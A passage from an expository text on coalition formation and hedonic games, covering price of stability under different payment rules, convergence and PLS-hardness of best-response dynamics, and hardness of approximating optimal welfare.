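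The argument needs submodularity, but in an additively separable game without negative values, an agent adds more to a larger coalition. An agent who moves alone towards its optimal companions may therefore get almost nothing until those companions move too.

The price of stability depends on the payment rule. Under the Fair Value rule, a move changes total profit by exactly the mover's gain, so the optimum is stable and the price of stability is 1. Under the Labor Union rule, a company that loses a worker loses at most that worker's pay, so total profit rises by at least the mover's gain and the price of stability is again 1. The optimum is even strong Nash stable under this rule, because no worker's pay falls when colleagues join or leave, so a group that gained by moving would raise total pay, which equals total profit.

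The Shapley rule can make every stable state much worse than the optimum. Suppose company 2 earns 1 as soon as it employs anybody. Company 1 earns 1/10 from worker 1 and 1/9 from each of nine other workers. The best arrangement sends only worker 1 to company 2, for a total profit of 2. But a second worker would get half of company 2's profit without adding anything to it. Workers keep switching until company 2 has eight of them and company 1 has two. Total profit is then 11/9, and no stable state has more, so the price of stability is about 1.64. With $n$ workers, the same construction gives a price of stability of $2-\frac4{n+1}$, which approaches the price of anarchy as $n$ grows.

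### Approaching half of the optimum quickly

The same argument gives a bound before the moves end. Let $P$ be the current profit and $g_i$ the most that worker $i$ could gain by switching. Worker $i$'s pay plus $g_i$ is at least what $i$ would earn at its optimal company, so

$$2P+\sum_i g_i\ \ge\ \text{OPT}.$$

If $P$ is below half of the optimum, some worker can therefore gain at least $(\text{OPT}-2P)/n$. Suppose the worker with the most to gain always moves next. Under the Fair Value and Labor Union rules, profit rises by at least this worker's gain, so each move shrinks the gap between $P$ and $\text{OPT}/2$ by at least a share $2/n$ of itself. After

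$$\left\lceil\frac n2\ln\frac1\varepsilon\right\rceil$$

moves, profit is at least $(1-\varepsilon)\,\text{OPT}/2$ from any start. With 100 workers, 231 moves are enough to reach 49.5% of the optimum. Profit never falls afterwards, however long the workers need to settle down.

Under the Shapley rule, a move can lower profit, as in the last example, but the game has a potential function. For a company with a team of $q$ workers, the potential is the sum over $s=1,\dots,q$ of $\frac1s$ times the average profit that a random $s$ of them would earn. For company 2 in the example, this is $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1q$, the same expression as in the network design game. The potential lies between $P$ and $H(n)P$, and each move raises it by exactly the mover's gain, so it approaches $\text{OPT}/2$ as profit did under the other rules. Profit is then at least $(1-\varepsilon)\,\text{OPT}/(2H(n))$. For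 100 workers, this bound is about 9.5% of the optimum after 231 moves.

Under the Labor Union rule, $n$ workers who all start without a job reach a stable state in exactly $n$ moves. Each joins the company that pays them most and has no reason to leave, because their pay never falls and offers from other companies can only get worse as those companies hire more people. Augustine and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial number of moves can always reach an exactly stable state from other starts. If workers start with a pay of at least 1, can never earn more than $W$, and move only for a raise by more than a factor of $1+\alpha$, they stop after on the order of $\frac n\alpha\log W$ moves. The resulting state has at least $1/(2+\alpha)$ of the optimal profit.

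### Why exact stability can take so long

Reaching an exactly stable state can be much harder than reaching half of the optimal profit. Suppose exactly two workers have each skill, so that workers are the nodes of a graph and skills are its edges. Under the Fair Value rule, a worker earns only from skills that no colleague has. (Augustine and colleagues also credit the worker with half of each skill shared with a colleague, but the company would keep that skill if the worker left.) With two companies, every worker therefore wants to be apart from those who share their most valuable skills. Finding a stable state is then the local max-cut problem, a standard hard problem in local search.

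Such problems belong to the class PLS (polynomial local search). The task in a PLS problem is to find a solution that no small change improves, and one can quickly check whether a small change improves a given solution. PLS-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and computer scientists believe that none of them can be solved in polynomial time.

Gairing and Savani prove that finding a Nash stable partition in a symmetric additively separable game is PLS-complete. They reduce from a game in which agents choose between two parties, where finding a stable outcome is PLS-complete. A hedonic game allows any number of coalitions, so they add two special agents to ensure that a stable partition has exactly two. Each ordinary agent and each special agent value each other at $W$, which is larger than the sum of the absolute values of all the original edge weights. The special agents dislike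 each other so much that they are never together in a stable partition. Each ordinary agent then joins one of them, and because it values both at $W$, its choice depends only on the original edge weights.

Brandt and colleagues show that agents in such games can make exponentially many moves, even if the coalition an agent wants to join can veto the move. This requires values that differ enormously. If all values are whole numbers between $-K$ and $K$, each move raises welfare by at least 2, and welfare lies between $-n(n-1)K$ and $n(n-1)K$, so agents can make at most $n(n-1)K$ moves. For 100 agents who value each other at 1 or −1, the limit is 9,900 moves.

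Gairing and Savani show that in symmetric games, finding an individually stable partition is PLS-complete, whereas a contractually Nash stable one can be found in polynomial time. The latter is easier because contractual Nash stability lets members of a coalition veto a departure, so two members who value each other positively never separate.

Values don't have to be symmetric for the moves to end quickly. Suppose every agent values each friend at $x\ge0$ and everyone else at a negative number, and the receiving coalition can veto moves. An agent who leaves a coalition of size $s$ for one that then has size $t$ gains some amount of at least $\delta$. Each of its $t-1$ new companions gains $x$, since they would otherwise object, and each of its $s-1$ old companions loses at most $x$. Welfare therefore changes by at least

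$$\delta+x(t-s).$$

This can be negative for a single move, but Brandt and colleagues prove that over any sequence of moves, however long, the differences $t-s$ add up to half the change in the sum of the squared coalition sizes. Their total is therefore at least $-n(n-1)/2$. Since each move also contributes at least $\delta$ and welfare can't rise forever, the moves must end. For 100 agents with values of 1 and −1, there are at most 24,750 moves. The same calculation shows that welfare never falls by more than $x\,n(n-1)/2$ from any start.

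### One move each, or half a million

When both the coalition an agent leaves and the one it joins must consent, every move raises welfare. Zech and Bullinger study this rule in additively separable games where all $n$ agents start alone. They prove that if the agents can reach a stable partition with $k$ coalitions, they can reach it in $n-k$ moves, so no agent has to move twice.

The proof starts from the fact that each final coalition contains exactly one agent who never moved. Every other member can join that agent's coalition directly from being alone, in the order in which they last moved originally. Nobody can object to a mover's departure, since the mover leaves nobody behind. Nobody objects to the arrival either, because everyone in the coalition was also there for the mover's last move in the original sequence. Anyone else who was there at that point left later, and the mover can't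 value them positively, because the mover would have vetoed their departure.

This shortcut requires knowing the final partition and the original order, and agents who move without a plan may take exponentially longer. Zech and Bullinger construct a game in which $k$ ranked groups of agents move like the digits of a binary counter. Each time a group moves, all lower groups must complete their full sequence of moves both before and after it. Every additional group therefore doubles the number of moves. With $k=20$ the game has 231 agents, and a sequence of consented moves can have more than 524,000 steps.

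The construction relies on agents in lower groups valuing agents in higher groups who are indifferent to them. Without such pairs, an agent can join another only if both value each other positively. Each then prevents the other from leaving, so every agent moves at most once. If $s$ agents value somebody who is indifferent to them, Zech and Bullinger give an order that needs at most $s^s+n$ moves.

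If the agents don't start alone, some may get stuck with negative utility, as Ada does. Deciding whether some sequence of consented moves leads to a stable partition in which nobody has negative utility is NP-hard, even if all values are 1 or −1.

### Predicting whether the moves will end

Unless both coalitions must consent unanimously, the moves may never end. Zech and Bullinger prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether *some* sequence of moves from a given partition reaches a stable one, and coNP-hard to decide whether *every* sequence does. Both results hold for every pair of voting quotas except full unanimity on both sides, so they apply even when a move requires 99% approval from each coalition.

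The proof encodes the exact cover problem in the agents' moves. Some agents represent elements and others represent sets of three elements. The element agents gather in groups, and a set agent can leave its starting coalition only for a group that consists of exactly its own three elements. Another agent, $\beta$, wants to join that starting coalition but dislikes the set agents. It can join only after enough of them have left, which is possible only if an exact cover exists. When $\beta$ moves, it leaves another agent, $\gamma$, alone and free to move.

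For the first question, the free agent joins a part of the game that would otherwise cycle forever and stops the cycle. For the second, it starts a cycle in a part that would otherwise stabilize. In both cases, predicting the outcome requires solving the exact cover problem, so a coach who knows every runner's preferences may still be unable to tell whether a proposed grouping will ever lead to a stable one.

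### Average welfare when groups keep moving

A guarantee on average welfare can hold even if the moves never end. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2018), in *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics*, study a process that at each step draws a group size $k$ with probability proportional to $1/k$, then a group of that size uniformly at random. The group makes the joint move that maximises its members' total utility while everyone else stays put. The model assumes that members can compensate each other, so a member's own utility may fall, and these steps are not always deviations in the sense of the earlier sections.

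The guarantee depends on a condition called coalitional smoothness. Fix a target outcome and put the players in any order. First let all of them switch to their target strategies, and record the first player's utility. Then return to the current outcome $\pi$, let everyone except the first player switch, and record the second player's utility. Continue until only the last player switches. The game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-coalitionally smooth if some target makes the recorded utilities add up to at least

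$$\lambda\,\text{OPT}-\mu\,SW(\pi)$$

for every current outcome and every order.

In a strong Nash stable outcome, at least one player wouldn't gain if everyone switched. Among the remaining players, at least one wouldn't gain if all of them switched, and so on. Ordering the players this way shows that current welfare is at least the recorded total, and therefore at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ of the optimum.

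The random process doesn't need a stable outcome. The group that chance picks does at least as well in total as it would by switching to the target. Because of the weights $1/k$, the expected total for such a switch is exactly $1/H(n)$ times the average recorded total over all orders. If utilities are never negative, the players outside the group can't reduce the sum, so expected welfare after the step is at least

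$$\frac{\lambda\,\text{OPT}-\mu\,SW(\pi)}{H(n)}.$$

In the long run, average welfare is therefore at least $\lambda/(H(n)+\mu)$ times the optimum. Bachrach and colleagues also prove that the average over the first $T$ steps is at least $\frac{T-1}{2T}$ times this bound.

They don't discuss hedonic games, but the argument works for fractional games with symmetric, non-negative weights. A group can always leave and copy the optimal partition among its own members. The recorded utilities then add up to at least $\text{OPT}/2$, by the same argument as for the core, which removes the members of each optimal coalition one at a time. This gives $\lambda=\frac12$ and $\mu=0$, and expected welfare after every step is at least

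$$\frac{\text{OPT}}{2H(n)},$$

whatever the partition was before. The same bound holds for modified fractional and additively separable games with such weights.

For 100 agents, the bound is about 9.6% of the optimal welfare. In the star with one very heavy edge, the only Nash stable partition has about 2% of the optimal welfare, so agents who never settle can have higher average welfare than agents who reach a stable partition. The bound also applies to the nine-agent graph in which no partition is stable against moves by one or two agents. Under this random process, its agents average at least 17% of the optimal welfare.

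The guarantee fails when values can be negative. Suppose that when two agents are together, the first gains 1 and the second loses 3. If the random draw contains only the first agent, it joins the second and welfare is −2. If the draw includes the second, they separate. They are together after a third of all steps, so average welfare is −2/3, whereas staying apart would give 0.

### Computing a good partition to start from

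In symmetric additively separable games, agents who start at a good partition can only raise welfare, so whoever chooses the starting partition would like to compute a good one. Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar (2025), in *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a partition within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the optimal welfare, for any $\varepsilon>0$. Their proof needs only the values 1, 0 and a fixed negative number such as −1, whereas an earlier proof used negative values that grow in magnitude with the number of agents.

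The hardness proof uses a game with one popular agent, whom everyone values at 1. The other agents value each other at 0 if an edge joins them in a given graph and at −1 otherwise. The best coalition consists of the popular agent and the largest clique in the graph. Any partition with good welfare can be turned into a large clique by removing agents who have a non-neighbour in the popular agent's coalition. Approximating welfare is therefore as hard as approximating the largest clique, a famously hard problem.

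The price of stability in this game is 1, and its values are small enough that agents reach a stable partition within $n(n-1)$ moves from any start. But no start computable in polynomial time can guarantee that the agents finish within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the optimum, because simulating their moves would give a polynomial-time algorithm with the same guarantee. A maximum-weight matching, which can be computed in polynomial time, comes within a factor of $n$.

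The outlook is better if the values of all pairs add up to at least 0. Bullinger and colleagues give a randomised algorithm for this case that comes within a factor of order $\log n$. They first show that two coalitions are enough to get half of the optimal welfare. Toss a coin for each coalition of an optimal partition to decide which of two large coalitions its members join. Agents who were together stay together, and any other two agents end up together with probability 1/2. If $V$ is the welfare of the grand coalition, expected welfare is

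$$\text{OPT}+\tfrac12(V-\text{OPT})=\tfrac12(\text{OPT}+V),$$

which is at least half of the optimum when $V\ge0$. An existing algorithm for grouping similar items then finds a good division into two coalitions.

High welfare is easier still to reach in random games. Suppose any two agents are enemies with a fixed probability, and agents value friends at 1 and enemies at $-n$. The largest group of mutual friends has a size of order $\log n$. A greedy method that keeps adding compatible agents puts most agents into groups of that order, which gives a constant share of the optimal welfare with high probability. Bullinger and colleagues also consider teams that need people in $k$ different roles, with at most one person per role. Greedy methods still get a constant share if people in different roles are incompatible with a probability of at most order $1/k$. If that probability is constant,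 the guarantee weakens to a factor of $\log n$.
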